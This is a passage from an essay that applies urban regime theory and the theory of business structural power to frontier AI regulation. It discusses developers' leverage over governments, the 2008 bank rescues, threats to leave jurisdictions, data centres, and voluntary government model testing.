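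The hardest agenda for a regime is expanding opportunities for poorer residents. Employers and colleges must provide real opportunities, and young people with good reason to be cynical must believe in those opportunities enough to use them. If either side holds back, the other is likely to give up. Stone found only hints of regimes with this agenda, including in the work of BUILD, a community organisation in Baltimore, and in Chicago under Mayor Harold Washington.

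Progressive regimes are the most relevant to frontier AI because Stone describes their task as complex regulation and considers it harder than development. These governments want private investment to continue, but on different terms. They have to monitor firms and find a suitable mix of inducements and penalties, knowing that firms could invest elsewhere. They also need voters who stay interested and understand the trade-offs. In some cities, citizens sit on oversight boards, and in San Francisco they have voted directly on limits to development.

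Requiring AI developers by law to test their models and reduce the risks is a similar task. Supporters of such a law generally want the companies to keep operating, but more carefully. The task may be harder in one respect, because citizens would have trouble doing the monitoring that Stone thinks regulation needs. Anyone in a city can see whether a builder has demolished a protected theatre, but few people outside a developer can see how thoroughly it tested a model.

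Stone also drew a diagram showing that a regime needs more resources to be viable as its task becomes more difficult. By this logic, a legislature that passes an ambitious safety law but gives the agency only a handful of staff has chosen a progressive agenda with the resources of a maintenance regime. The diagram has no measured units, so it cannot show how many staff would be enough.

### Do regimes exist wherever scholars look for them?

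The theory quickly became popular, and many scholars began to call any group of cooperating public and private actors a regime. According to Smith, Karen Mossberger and Gerry Stoker complained that some studies assume every city has a regime. Under this loose usage, a coalition formed to build a single stadium might qualify, even if it dissolves when the stadium opens.

Stone's own criteria are stricter. A regime needs a recognisable agenda, fairly stable membership, and arrangements that bring in enough resources to act on that agenda. A researcher who applies these criteria can find that a city has no regime. Richard DeLeon reached this conclusion about San Francisco, where he described an "antiregime" that residents had built to block a return to development politics. The theory can therefore be defended against this objection, but only if researchers are willing to report when they find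 no regime.

Scholars disagree about whether regime theory applies outside American cities. Jonathan Davies, whose work Smith summarises, argued that it was a mistake to look for urban regimes in Britain. In his account, American regimes had grown out of mutual dependence between government and business, whereas British governments had created formal partnerships in which public authorities kept control of decisions and business often had a largely symbolic role. Defenders answered that the theory works abroad if researchers apply it properly. *Domesticating Urban Theory?* (Wood 2004) critically examines this defence using studies of business in British cities.

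The period matters as well as the place. American cities received large federal grants for urban renewal after 1949, and property interests had obvious reasons to help mayors apply for them. Smith notes that federal policy may have produced, or at least encouraged, regime politics. Stone's emphasis on federal money in New Haven is consistent with this.

Davies's finding is a warning for AI policy because an advisory council that includes developers could also be mostly symbolic. The important evidence would be whether the government can still achieve its aims when the developers stop helping.

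### Economic constraint and the question of who rules

Other critics think Stone overstates how much political choice matters. In *City Limits* (1981), Paul Peterson argued that cities compete for investment and residents, so any sensible city government will put growth first. On this view, coalitions matter little, because economic pressure would lead most of them to similar policies.

Stone concedes that cities are constrained because capital can move elsewhere. But he points out that many cities that are very attractive to investors impose few restrictions on them, while even declining cities often contain areas where investors want to build and might accept conditions. A city's attractiveness to investors therefore cannot fully explain how much it regulates. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that economics determines everything, though it does not show how much choice cities have.

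Domhoff agrees with Stone about much of what happened in Atlanta but thinks he is wrong about who holds power. He favours the growth-coalition theory of the sociologist Harvey Molotch, in which landowners and developers organise to raise the value of land and draw government into their plans. Domhoff thinks their desire for rents and profits is fairly fixed, as is people's attachment to their homes, and that Stone's talk of fluid preferences hides the conflict between the two. He also argues that officials can rarely find any partner except the landed elite, so development regimes are the norm and most of Stone's other types are rare or imaginary.

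San Francisco is his main example. Activists there used lawsuits, demonstrations and ballot initiatives against motorways and high-rise buildings. The growth coalition conceded little until this opposition became costly, and then it negotiated. Activists won affordable housing that non-profit organisations would build, and meetings with developers before new projects began.

In a 2005 paper that Domhoff quotes, Stone replied that an established regime mostly crowds out other ways of acting and does not dominate people in the ordinary sense. He argued that simple resistance can be a mistake because it leaves opponents isolated and the regime's central operations untouched. Domhoff answers that groups with no resources are already isolated, so they lose little by protesting.

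Domhoff seems right that Stone underestimated resistance as a way to gain a place in the bargaining. But the San Francisco case also supports part of Stone's theory. The activists could delay a high-rise by opposing it, but they needed money, land and the cooperation of former opponents to get affordable housing built. Domhoff himself calls the result a coalition "of sorts".

Domhoff's other objection may be more important for national policy. Stone starts from the weakness of American city governments, which Domhoff says growth coalitions helped cause. Between about 1890 and 1920, as working-class and socialist voters were gaining strength, these coalitions promoted changes that made city government easier to control. If so, officials depended on business partly because of its earlier political victories. A government's present dependence on AI developers would also need a historical explanation,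 and some of it could turn out to result from choices that officials might have made differently.

Two further criticisms of Stone's account concern groups outside the elite and the role of race. Jones-Correa and Wong (2015), in *Whose Politics?*, argue that neighbourhood organisations, unions and immigrant groups can sustain their own political agendas without the elite. McGovern (2019), in *Analyzing Urban Politics*, reports a growing complaint that theories based on political economy treat race as secondary. Stone wrote at length about race in Atlanta, but he mostly explained the coalition by what each side could contribute, which leaves less room for racism as a cause in its own right.

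### Stone's later reassessment

Stone later saw the Atlanta regime as the product of a particular period. In *Now and Then*, he dates the era of redevelopment from about 1945 to 1980, when political and business leaders shared the task of rebuilding their cities for the car. Since then, organised business leadership has weakened in many cities, while universities, hospitals and charitable foundations have become more important. Many powerful businesspeople have no plan for the city as a whole and look only for profitable deals.

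Atlanta's business leaders once supported public transport as part of their plans for the city, but by 2015 Atlanta's system was the only one in the United States without state funding. Stone inferred that the business elite had either lost interest in public transport or lost its influence over the state's Republican leaders.

Stone (2015), in *Reflections on Regime Politics From Governing Coalition to Urban Political Order*, proposed replacing the idea of an urban regime with a broader, multi-tiered "political order". He saw little reason to expect stable, cohesive governing coalitions in today's cities. Rast (2015), in *Urban Regime Theory and the Problem of Change*, broadly welcomed Stone's turn from explaining stability to explaining change.

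This revision drops the cohesive business elite from the theory but keeps the city's need for private actors to invest, hire and build. Without such an elite, officials may have to assemble different partners for each project. Smith adds that a global company has less interest in the long-term future of any one city than a local bank or newspaper did, so the partners may also be less committed.

### From a city to a nation

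Stone meant the basic idea to apply to nations as well as cities. He describes a regime, "whether national or local", as the set of arrangements that connects elected government with private investment. His claim that even strong states need private cooperation covers only changes to activities that private actors carry out.

Stone's theory is also limited to countries with elected governments and mainly private investment, such as the United States, Britain and France. It does not cover China, which has important AI developers but no competitive national elections. Chinese officials may well depend on those developers, but Stone's argument does not establish that they do.

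Within the countries it does cover, a national government has several powers that Mayor Jackson lacked.

Many national governments issue their own currency, and those that borrow in it can finance large projects more easily than Jackson, who needed outside investors and lenders. They still have to find engineers willing to work for them and chips that other buyers have not already reserved, and spending too much can cause inflation.

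National governments can also rewrite property and contract law and enforce it in national courts, so they can make a developer disclose documents or pay heavy damages. Hochschild notes that American cities have no court system of comparable importance. National courts can also rule against the government, so this power also has limits.

Armed forces and police could close a data centre or guard it against theft, but they would be much less useful for getting its staff to do careful research.

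Control over borders may be the largest difference between a national government and a city government. Companies and institutions can often leave a city without leaving its region, as Atlanta's baseball team did when it moved to a neighbouring county. A national government can restrict exports of chips, block some foreign takeovers and limit what foreign firms sell in its territory. A developer that wanted to escape American law would have to move its staff and replace data centres that use hundreds of megawatts.

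This advantage belongs mainly to a developer's home state, where it has its headquarters and main assets. A host state, where the developer only sells or operates, is closer to Atlanta's position. It can fine the developer or bar it from the market, but the developer can withdraw its product and keep most of its business.

These national powers mostly increase what a government can forbid and what it can buy. Stone's argument therefore applies best to rules that require skilled private work, and least well to simple prohibitions enforced by a home state.

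The stable coalition is less likely to carry over to frontier AI regulation. Atlanta's leaders dealt with one another face to face, and its banks' loans and property were concentrated in the city. Hochschild suggests that such close relationships matter much more in city than in national politics. Frontier developers sell to customers in many countries, so they may care less about any one government's success than Atlanta's bankers did about the mayor's.

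A national test of the theory would resemble Jackson's first years in office. Voters would elect a government that promised strict rules for frontier AI, the courts would uphold those rules, and developers would do only what the law clearly required. If the rules still made the models safer, the government would have needed much less cooperation than Stone's argument implies.

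## Dependence on private investment

A government may drop a strict law before any developer resists it, because officials fear that the law would drive investment away. This fear can give firms influence even if they do not lobby and belong to no governing coalition. Political scientists call this influence the structural power of business, and firms have it because government needs what they control.

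### Why officials defer to business

The best-known account of this power is Lindblom's *Politics and Markets*, which argues that governments have to induce firms to invest and hire because they cannot simply command them to. Voters blame the government when jobs disappear or growth slows, so it offers firms tax breaks, roads and subsidies, and considers how its other policies will affect them. Lindblom called this the "privileged position of business". Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* quotes his point that an official "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured" into granting it, but only has to understand what the job requires.

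Blokland's example is the car factory that Tesla opened in the German state of Brandenburg in 2022. The factory was to start with 12,000 employees, in a state of about two and a half million people that had lost many residents since reunification. Senior politicians met Elon Musk repeatedly. The project required clearing 300 hectares of forest, building new access roads and relocating a railway station. Local opponents used environmental and planning procedures to slow it down, and Tesla missed its planned start in July 2021 by about eight months. Musk complained about the rules but did not abandon the project. Although Brandenburg's politicians badly wanted the factory, it still had to comply with the law.

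Lindblom did not think that business always wins, and even thought that governments had slowly gained authority over firms in the decades before 1977. Blokland adds that deregulation and privatisation soon reversed the trend. This is a problem for any simple version of the theory, because governments needed private investment throughout. That need alone cannot explain why business lost power in one period and gained it in the next.

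The sociologist Fred Block explained the mechanism in more detail in a 1977 essay, now available from Jacobin as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. Block was a Marxist, but he rejected the common Marxist idea that capitalists consciously direct the state. He thought most of them were too busy pursuing profits to have a plan for society. The people who run the state have to care about the whole economy, because tax revenue and borrowing depend on it and because voters turn against governments when unemployment is high. Since private investors largely determine the level of economic activity, they have a kind of veto over policy, even if they never discuss using it.

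Block called the relevant variable business confidence. It is the sum of firms' judgements about a country's political and economic climate, including whether taxes will rise and whether agencies will interfere. He described what might happen after voters elect a government that promises major reforms:

1. Speculators expect inflation and sell the country's currency.
2. The government can reassure them by giving up its reforms. If it presses on, prices rise and money leaves the country.
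3. The government then imposes controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange.
4. The controls threaten more firms, which invest less, and unemployment rises.
5. The government loses its majority, or the army removes it.

Chile under Salvador Allende was one of the cases Block had in mind. He accepted that business leaders sometimes conspire against such governments but considered the conspiracies "basically superfluous", because investors who each looked after their own money would produce the same result.

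Block also identified periods when the veto fails. In a major war, the state controls the movement of capital, and military production keeps the economy busy. In a deep depression, investment has already collapsed, so firms have little left to withhold. In an epilogue that Jacobin published in 2020, Block argued that Franklin Roosevelt could take the United States off the gold standard in 1933 partly because investors had no safer country to move their money to. In Emerson's terms, the investors had lost their alternatives.

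Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, found some statistical support for the general claim. In 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984, low business investment went together with reductions in corporate tax burdens, and the reductions were larger during economic crises. The larger reductions in crises fit Block's main argument better than they fit his exception for depressions, although the crises of the 1970s were much milder than that of the 1930s. The correlation could also arise without dependence on business, since a government might cut taxes in a slump because it believes that tax cuts are good economic policy.

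Block was writing about programmes that alarm investors across a whole economy. A law that makes a few developers test their models is much narrower, and a company deciding whether to build a steel mill may hardly notice it. His mechanism would apply to such a law only if AI accounted for a large part of all investment, or if other firms took the law as a sign that they would be regulated too.

### Why a threat need not be spoken

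Firms also have instrumental power, the influence they gain through deliberate political action such as lobbying, donations and hiring former officials. Culpepper and Reinke compare business to a poker player in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*. Structural power is the cards in her hand, and instrumental power is everything else that helps her win, including a good poker face and opponents who hope she will give them a job.

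Many scholars had assumed that structural power works automatically, while instrumental power takes effort. Culpepper and Reinke argue that each can work either way.

| | Works without any action by the firm | The firm has to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural power | Officials expect a policy to reduce investment and avoid it | The firm rejects the government's terms because it has good alternatives |
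| Instrumental power | Officials come from business, or hope to work there later | The firm lobbies or donates to campaigns |

Suppose a minister is considering a law that would require outside audits of frontier models. She reads that a developer is choosing between her country and a neighbouring one for a new data centre, and she quietly drops the audit requirement. The developer has not threatened anyone and may not know she was considering the law. A researcher would find no evidence of the developer's influence in its lobbying records.

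The minister could also be wrong. Perhaps the developer had already chosen her country for its cheap electricity and would have accepted the audits. This kind of power depends on what officials believe firms will do, so it can be just as effective when they are mistaken. In some ways a firm benefits from making no open threat, because a government can defy a threat to see whether the firm will carry it out.

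Automatic structural power is therefore as hard to study as Stone's claim about feasibility. Some researchers have responded by using formal models to examine whether investors would behave as officials fear. Others, including Culpepper and Reinke, have looked for rare occasions when a firm had to reveal its bargaining position.

### Taxes that investors see coming

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, used a formal model to examine the claim that every government under capitalism must protect the essential interests of those who own productive wealth. They concluded that the claim is false in a static sense, because with the right taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is compatible with continued private investment. But the state may be dependent in a dynamic sense, because a policy that would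 not reduce investment once in force can reduce it while investors are anticipating it.

A much simpler case than theirs shows how both results can be true. An owner has some profit and can either spend it on herself now or invest it for a year. Each unit she invests returns 1.2 units, which she then spends. Assume that the return is certain, that she knows the tax rates in both years, and that the tax falls only on what she spends on herself. Profit that she reinvests is exempt. For each unit of consumption she gives up now, she gets this much next year:

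1.2 × (1 − next year's tax rate) ÷ (1 − this year's tax rate)

With no tax, an owner who gives up one unit of consumption to invest gets 1.2 units next year. If the tax is 30 per cent in both years, investing one unit means giving up only 0.70 of consumption now, because she would otherwise have paid the other 0.30 in tax. Next year she keeps 0.84 of the 1.2 after tax. Since 0.84 divided by 0.70 is 1.2, the trade-off is unchanged. The tax leaves her poorer, which might change how much she wants to save, but it does not make investing less attractive compared with spending.

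If the same 30 per cent tax starts next year, a unit invested costs her a full unit now and brings only 0.84 later, so she would do better to spend the money at once. In this example, any new tax above about 17 per cent would push her return per unit of after-tax cost below 1. A rise from 30 to 40 per cent reduces that return less, to about 1.03. Once the new rate is in force and she expects it to last, the return goes back to 1.2.

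The harm therefore comes from the waiting period. A government could shorten it by acting quickly, but democracies debate taxes in public, often for months, and a party may announce its plans in an election campaign long before it can pass them. A government could avoid the problem once by taking investors by surprise, but they might then expect it to do so again.

The static result also depends on the kind of tax. If the government instead took 30 per cent of the gain on each investment, the owner's gain would fall from 0.2 to 0.14 and her return to 1.14, however long the tax had been in place. Przeworski and Wallerstein showed only that a government determined to redistribute income has at least some ways to do it without losing investment.

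Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995), in *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, found that the ability to move capital abroad further constrains governments only when investors expect taxes to rise. While taxes are stable, a government with the right instruments can collect substantial revenue from uninvested profits whether or not capital can leave. Wallerstein and Przeworski therefore doubted that capital mobility explained the fall in tax rates over the previous fifteen years.

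Most rules for frontier AI aren't taxes. If a government bans a model, the investment in that model may return nothing. A ban does not take an equal share of spending in both years, so its effect on the return does not cancel out. A duty to test models lies between a ban and a harmless tax. If testing cost 0.05 for each unit invested, the return in the example would fall from 1.2 to 1.15. The owner would still invest, and the public would get its tests, if her best alternative returned 1.1, but not if it returned 1.18.

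The result about timing probably applies better to regulation. A developer that expects a strict law but cannot guess its terms has a reason to postpone a new project, and years of argument could deter more investment than a clear rule with modest costs. But developers have a reason to hurry if they expect the law to exempt models released before a certain date.

### The bank rescues of 2008

In October 2008, a few weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the American and British governments tried to put public money into all their large banks. They wanted healthy banks to take part because, if only weak banks took the money, accepting it would mark them as failures and the government would own shares only in the worst banks. Healthy banks had good reasons to refuse, because the state would become a shareholder, reduce the value of existing shares and perhaps interfere in management.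 Culpepper and Reinke used memoirs, company accounts and interviews with senior policymakers to find out why the Americans succeeded and the British did not.

On 13 October the US Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, met the heads of nine major banks, whom he had summoned the night before. The head of Wells Fargo, which had avoided the worst mortgage lending, asked why he was there. Paulson pointed to the bank's regulators, who were in the room, and told him to expect a call the next day saying that his bank had too little capital and would not be able to raise more privately. All nine banks took government capital, $125 billion in total.

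In Britain, HSBC refused public capital. It told the government that it neither needed nor wanted the money and would go to court if officials tried to force it to accept. It also sent the head of its British business, rather than its chief executive or chairman, to meetings with the Chancellor. Barclays was weaker and kept the option of state money open, but after HSBC's refusal it raised private capital in the Middle East. The government's $111 billion went to the two banks that had no choice, Royal Bank of Scotland and the merged Lloyds and HBOS.

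Financial health does not explain the different outcomes. Between January 2007 and the crisis, HSBC lost 14 per cent of its market value, JP Morgan 13 per cent and Wells Fargo 7 per cent, while most other large banks lost nearly half. Instrumental power does not explain the outcomes either. American banks got terms they did not want even though they spent more on politics and had much more contact with the Treasury, and even though Paulson had run Goldman Sachs.

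Culpepper and Reinke argue that American regulators could badly damage Wells Fargo and JP Morgan because these banks earned most of their money in the United States. HSBC earned only about a fifth of its profits in Britain and made more in Hong Kong. It therefore had what game theorists call an outside option, meaning an acceptable result if it rejected the deal. HSBC could refuse without leaving Britain because it could withstand an angry regulator there.

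They then added France and Germany. In the table, the percentages are each healthy bank's share of income from its home country.

| Country | Healthy banks | Did all large banks take part? | Gain or loss to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Wells Fargo (100%), JP Morgan (75%) | Yes | $8–10 billion gain |
| France | Crédit Mutuel (94%), BNP Paribas (47%) | Yes | $1 billion gain |
| Britain | HSBC (22%) | No | $14 billion loss |
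| Germany | Deutsche Bank (27%) | No | $55 billion loss |

Culpepper and Reinke probably understate the British loss in dollars. They convert £12 billion to $14 billion, but at the exchange rate they use for another British figure, it would be about $19 billion.

The last column should not carry much weight anyway. The US government made more than $4 billion from the nine banks' warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. About $3 billion of this came from Wells Fargo, JP Morgan and Goldman Sachs, which had not needed the capital. That is a fair measure of what the government gained by making healthy banks join. The gain was substantial, but a similar sum would not have come close to covering the German loss, which mainly reflected how bad the rescued banks were.

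The evidence on which banks took part is stronger, and it suggests that banks cared more about keeping the state out than about the price. Culpepper and Reinke argue that HSBC did not refuse because the British price was too high. Britain asked for a 12 per cent dividend and the United States only 5 per cent, but they say the warrants made the American terms about as expensive for a healthy bank. They also note that Barclays avoided the state's money and then accepted private capital on even worse terms.

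British officials explained this differently, saying they had no legal power to force capital on a healthy bank. Culpepper and Reinke reply that American banks could also have gone to court but did not dare to. Both explanations may be partly right. It is also unclear how dependent on its home market a bank has to be before it gives in. BNP Paribas earned more than half its income abroad, yet Culpepper and Reinke class it with the weak banks. This doubtful case matters because the comparison covers only four countries.

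*Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (Culpepper 2016) is a useful correction to Lindblom and Block, who mostly describe what the state needs from firms. It treats structural power as dependencies that run both ways. Governments need large firms to invest and lend, and the firms need access to markets that governments regulate. A lucrative market therefore gives power to the state that controls it.

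By this reasoning, a developer's ability to defy a particular government depends more on how much of its future income that government could take away than on its size or wealth. A developer that earned 60 per cent of its revenue in its home state and 3 per cent in a small host state would be in Wells Fargo's position at home and HSBC's in the host state, even if both governments passed the same law. The home state's leverage also extends beyond revenue, since it can reach the developer's staff, offices and data centres.

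### How much growth comes from AI

A government that relies on AI for much of its economic growth has more reason to worry about investment than Block's general argument implies. Estimates of this reliance differ greatly, mostly because economists are answering different questions.

The most widely quoted figure comes from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former adviser to President Obama. He calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 per cent of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. This category includes a lot of computing unrelated to AI. The calculation also does not subtract imports. When an American company buys a server made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by the server's price. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate output, so the purchase adds nothing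 directly to it. Economists who adjust for imports get much smaller figures.

The spending has grown a great deal since then. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta plan to invest about $480 billion more in 2026 than in 2024. The American economy produces over $30 trillion a year, so the increase would add about 0.8 percentage points to growth in each of the two years if all of it bought American goods and labour for AI. The four companies' actual direct effect is smaller because they import many of their chips and build some data centres abroad, though other companies' spending would add to it.

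None of these figures measures how much growth the country would lose without AI. Some of the money, electricians and electricity would have gone to other projects, and interest rates might have been lower. A safety law also would not stop most of the spending. An official deciding whether to support a testing requirement needs to know how much investment it would deter, which cannot be worked out from AI's share of total growth.

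Officials might still reasonably worry about the figures. The companies add to growth only while their spending rises, so if they merely kept it at its present level, their contribution would drop to about zero. A few boards could cause this without any ill will towards the government. That is close to Block's veto, except that a handful of firms would make the decision.

### Threats to leave or withhold products

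AI companies have sometimes said publicly that they might leave a jurisdiction or withhold a product from it. Four such cases from 2023 and 2024 had quite different outcomes.

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act but would stop operating there if it could not. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with duties for developers of general-purpose models, and OpenAI stayed. The final version put most of these duties in a separate category from the "high-risk" rules that had worried Altman. His remark may have contributed to that, but European governments and companies were also asking for changes.

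In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after improving its privacy notices, introducing age checks and giving users a way to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI made most of the concessions even though Italy was a fairly small market, perhaps because it worried that other European regulators would do the same.

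In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. It followed through that September with a licence that excluded users based there. The EU did not repeal its laws in response. But Meta was giving these models away, so withholding them cost it little direct revenue, and Europeans could use other companies' models instead.

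The California case looks most like a success for the developers. In August 2024, OpenAI warned that S.B. 1047 could cause engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of the risk of their uses. It is hard to tell whether fear of losing the industry was decisive, because the companies were also lobbying heavily. A year later, he signed the milder law that is now in force.

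The threats to leave Europe had less effect than a proponent of structural power theory might expect. But public threats are probably a poor sample of the cases in which fear of losing a developer affects policy, because a developer has no need to threaten a government that gives way as soon as it imagines the developer leaving. Companies may make threats mainly when officials have already shown that they are not easily intimidated.

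The cases also include two kinds of threat. A developer that withholds a product loses sales and deprives users of something they may want. A company that moves a planned data centre can usually keep selling in the place it rejected, while that place loses construction work and tax revenue. If the company has another good site, moving the data centre costs it less than withholding a product would, so the threat to move should be more credible.

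### Data centres that cannot move

Tan and Thelen (2025) argue in *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition* that the growth of cloud computing has made it harder for technology companies to escape regulation. Earlier internet platforms such as Airbnb owned few physical assets and could shift operations to countries with lower taxes or more lenient rules. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now own enormous data centres that they cannot move, because the centres depend on particular plots of land and supplies of power.

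Tan and Thelen suggest that American technology executives became so friendly to Donald Trump partly because companies with more immovable property have more to fear from a hostile government. This is plausible, but they offer it as one explanation among several and have no direct evidence of the executives' motives. The three companies had also been building data centres for many years before their leaders changed their tone.

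A government has a lot of leverage over a finished data centre and much less over one that a company is still planning. If it treats existing sites badly, companies may not build the planned ones there. Planned sites matter a great deal now because companies are expanding so quickly. If construction slows, governments should gain leverage, since they will have more finished sites to tax and regulate and less future investment to lose. Their leverage over finished sites is also limited because chips are easier to move than buildings and companies replace them every few years.

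OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing. When a contract ends, a developer that rents can in principle move its work to another country if it finds enough spare capacity there, but the owner of the data center cannot move the building. A law could therefore put its duties on the owner, who finds it harder to leave, provided the owner is able to carry them out.

Tan and Thelen describe the big cloud companies as "choke points" in the economy because so many other organisations rely on them. When part of Amazon's cloud failed in December 2021, Netflix stopped working and two American airlines had to suspend services. An outage in October 2025 affected banks, the messaging service Signal and the British government's website. The US government also has multibillion-dollar cloud contracts, including for its armed forces.

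Depending on a company's existing services is different from needing its investment. If a company cancels a new data centre, the state gradually misses out on jobs and tax revenue, whereas hospitals and ministries could be in trouble within minutes if the company switches off a service they already use. In Emerson's terms, they have poor alternatives in the short run, even if they could move to many other cloud companies with a year's notice.

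But an outage is evidence of dependence, not of bargaining power. Amazon demanded nothing during its 2021 outage. If it deliberately cut off customers to punish a government, it would lose their revenue, break contracts and give them a strong reason to switch. If the government were its own, it would also be challenging a state with power over all its property. The threat is more believable when a government forces its own companies to cut off foreigners, and Tan and Thelen report that Europeans have become worried about this. In that case the cloud company's home state holds the power and exercises it through the company.

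Tan and Thelen also give a reason to doubt that modest regulation would frighten the cloud companies away from AI. They argue that the companies keep building because they fear missing out, and because slowing down would cast doubt on the huge sums they have already spent. A requirement to publish a safety report is unlikely to make such companies stop. But investment that rests so heavily on expectations could fall sharply for reasons unrelated to regulation. If a new law took effect shortly before the fall, many people would blame the law.

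### Losing investment and losing a race

American politicians who oppose strict rules for AI often also argue that such rules would let China get ahead. Tan and Thelen write that winning this contest had become a priority for both main parties even before the present competition to build ever more general AI. An official can fear losing to China without fearing the loss of investment, or the reverse, but both fears lead officials to be gentle with developers.

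An official who worries about investment wants spending and jobs from almost any industry, and might be satisfied if the money moved from AI to housing or medicine. An official who worries about the race wants the country to have the best models, even if they create few jobs. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had apparently cost far less to train than its American rivals, and technology shares fell because the huge spending on data centres looked less necessary. The first official would have worried that American companies would now invest less, and the second that a Chinese company had done so well.

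The two fears also have different remedies. An agreement between the United States and China to require the same tests would greatly reassure an official who feared losing the race, if each side could check the other's compliance. It would reassure an official less if the fear was of losing investment, because companies might still build less or put their money into other industries. The fear of losing investment is the relevant one for a state such as Brandenburg and for most small countries, since they have no realistic prospect of leading the race.

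A rule can raise serious concern about losing investment but little about falling behind China, or the reverse. Requiring developers to guard model weights against theft costs money, but it could help the United States stay ahead by keeping the weights out of Chinese hands. Limits on the size of data centres could slow American developers even if investors spent the same money on other American projects.

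Fear of losing a race with China might even strengthen the state. Block thought that business loses much of its veto in a major war, because the government directs production and companies would look unpatriotic if they held back. An intense contest with China could similarly make it easier for Washington to give orders to developers. Tan and Thelen report that Microsoft has already closed AI research operations in China and cut services to Chinese universities amid political tension, abandoning decades of effort to become a global company. But the United States is not at war, and it still relies on private companies to pay for most of the construction.

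Competition with China does not determine how much the US government asks of companies in return for its help, since the Biden and Trump administrations both wanted to stay ahead of China but disagreed about those conditions. A late Biden administration order offered federal land for data centres and called for AI safety safeguards. The Trump administration kept the aim of leading the world in AI but dropped conditions on security and renewable energy.

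## What regulators need from developers

A government willing to risk losing some investment must still find out whether developers obey its rules. How much help it needs from them depends on the rule. Police can enforce a ban on using AI to fake intimate pictures because victims will often report it. If a law requires developers to keep unreleased models off the open internet, the only reliable evidence of a breach may come from the developers' own staff and computers.

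### Six tasks, from easier to harder

Stone argued that a coalition can govern only if its resources match its agenda. The table applies this rule to six things a government might do about frontier AI. They are ordered by judgement, starting with the one that needs the least cooperation from developers.

| Task | What the regulator must know or do | Who holds the means | Can the law compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
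| Forbid a use | Notice the use and prove who is responsible | Mostly victims, police and other witnesses | Yes, unless the user is abroad or hard to trace |
| Register a model | Learn that the model exists and falls under the rule | The developer, though buyers and cloud companies can confirm some of it | Yes, if the developer sells the model |
| Require disclosure | Decide what to ask and spot false or missing answers | The developer, which has the records | It can compel an answer, but a regulator may not notice gaps |
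| Test for dangerous capabilities | Run demanding tests, preferably on a version without safeguards | The developer has the model, while some testers and chips are available elsewhere | It can compel access, but not the developer's best effort |
| Check use inside the company | Follow what unreleased models do, week after week | Almost entirely the developer | It can compel inspection, but inspectors need help to understand what they see |
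| Slow or stop development | Identify the training to stop and confirm that it has stopped | The developer and the owner of the data centre | Yes in the home state, but only indirectly elsewhere |

The last task is the hardest to place in the table because the cooperation it requires depends on how selective the slowdown is. A home state could stop all frontier training with little cooperation by closing a few enormous data centres, but this would also cut off other customers who use them. A selective slowdown belongs at the bottom of the table because officials would have to know which training to stop. If they wanted to stop only the training that makes models better at hacking, for example, even the developer might be unsure which training that is.

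Registration can work with limited help from developers. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes a proposal that she and two colleagues made in 2023. Developers would tell a national registry, in confidence, how much compute and data went into each of their most advanced models, what tests they had run and what they knew about the risks. They would not have to meet any safety standard. Businesses that buy a model's services would have to check its registration, much as employers check that a new worker may legally work in the country. Officials could then halt most commercial use of a model by suspending its registration. Buyers would do much of the enforcing, which in Emerson's terms would give the state another source of help. Their checks would not cover models that developers keep for their own use.

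Even a registry relies on the developer's records if the law defines frontier models by training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that this total is hard to define because it might or might not include failed training runs or the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A company could choose a way of counting that keeps it under the threshold, and a regulator who doubted the result would have to audit its training. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the rules to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research or compute. Auditors already know how to check spending, though a company's total spending would not show which of its models is dangerous.

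Disclosure is harder to enforce because a regulator can punish an omission only after discovering it. According to Hadfield, governments and the public know little about how developers build these models, or how the models behave, beyond what the companies have chosen to disclose. A law can require disclosure, but officials would still need leaks, injured parties or their own tests to find out what a company had left out.

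### Testing by agreement

The best-known government testers, in Britain and the United States, rely on developers to give them access voluntarily. The UK AI Security Institute has no statutory power to demand access to a model. It said in 2024 that it was not a regulator and that companies remained responsible for their decisions to release models. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had been working with the centre since 2024 and renegotiated their terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

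CAISI can test models before release and assess them afterwards. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testing these versions helps show whether a model can assist with dangerous requests that its safeguards would make it refuse. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use classified weapons information that developers lack.

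Since the agreements are voluntary, a developer can decline to submit a model, submit it with its safeguards on or too late for thorough tests, or release it after a worrying result. The government can decline to test a model or to share what it learned from classified work. More than 40 evaluations are good evidence that developers often cooperate without being ordered to, but weaker evidence of what a developer would do if a test threatened an important launch.

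In May, the White House was reportedly considering an executive order that would make review of AI models before release mandatory. But the framework it finalised in August for testing models' hacking abilities was voluntary, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

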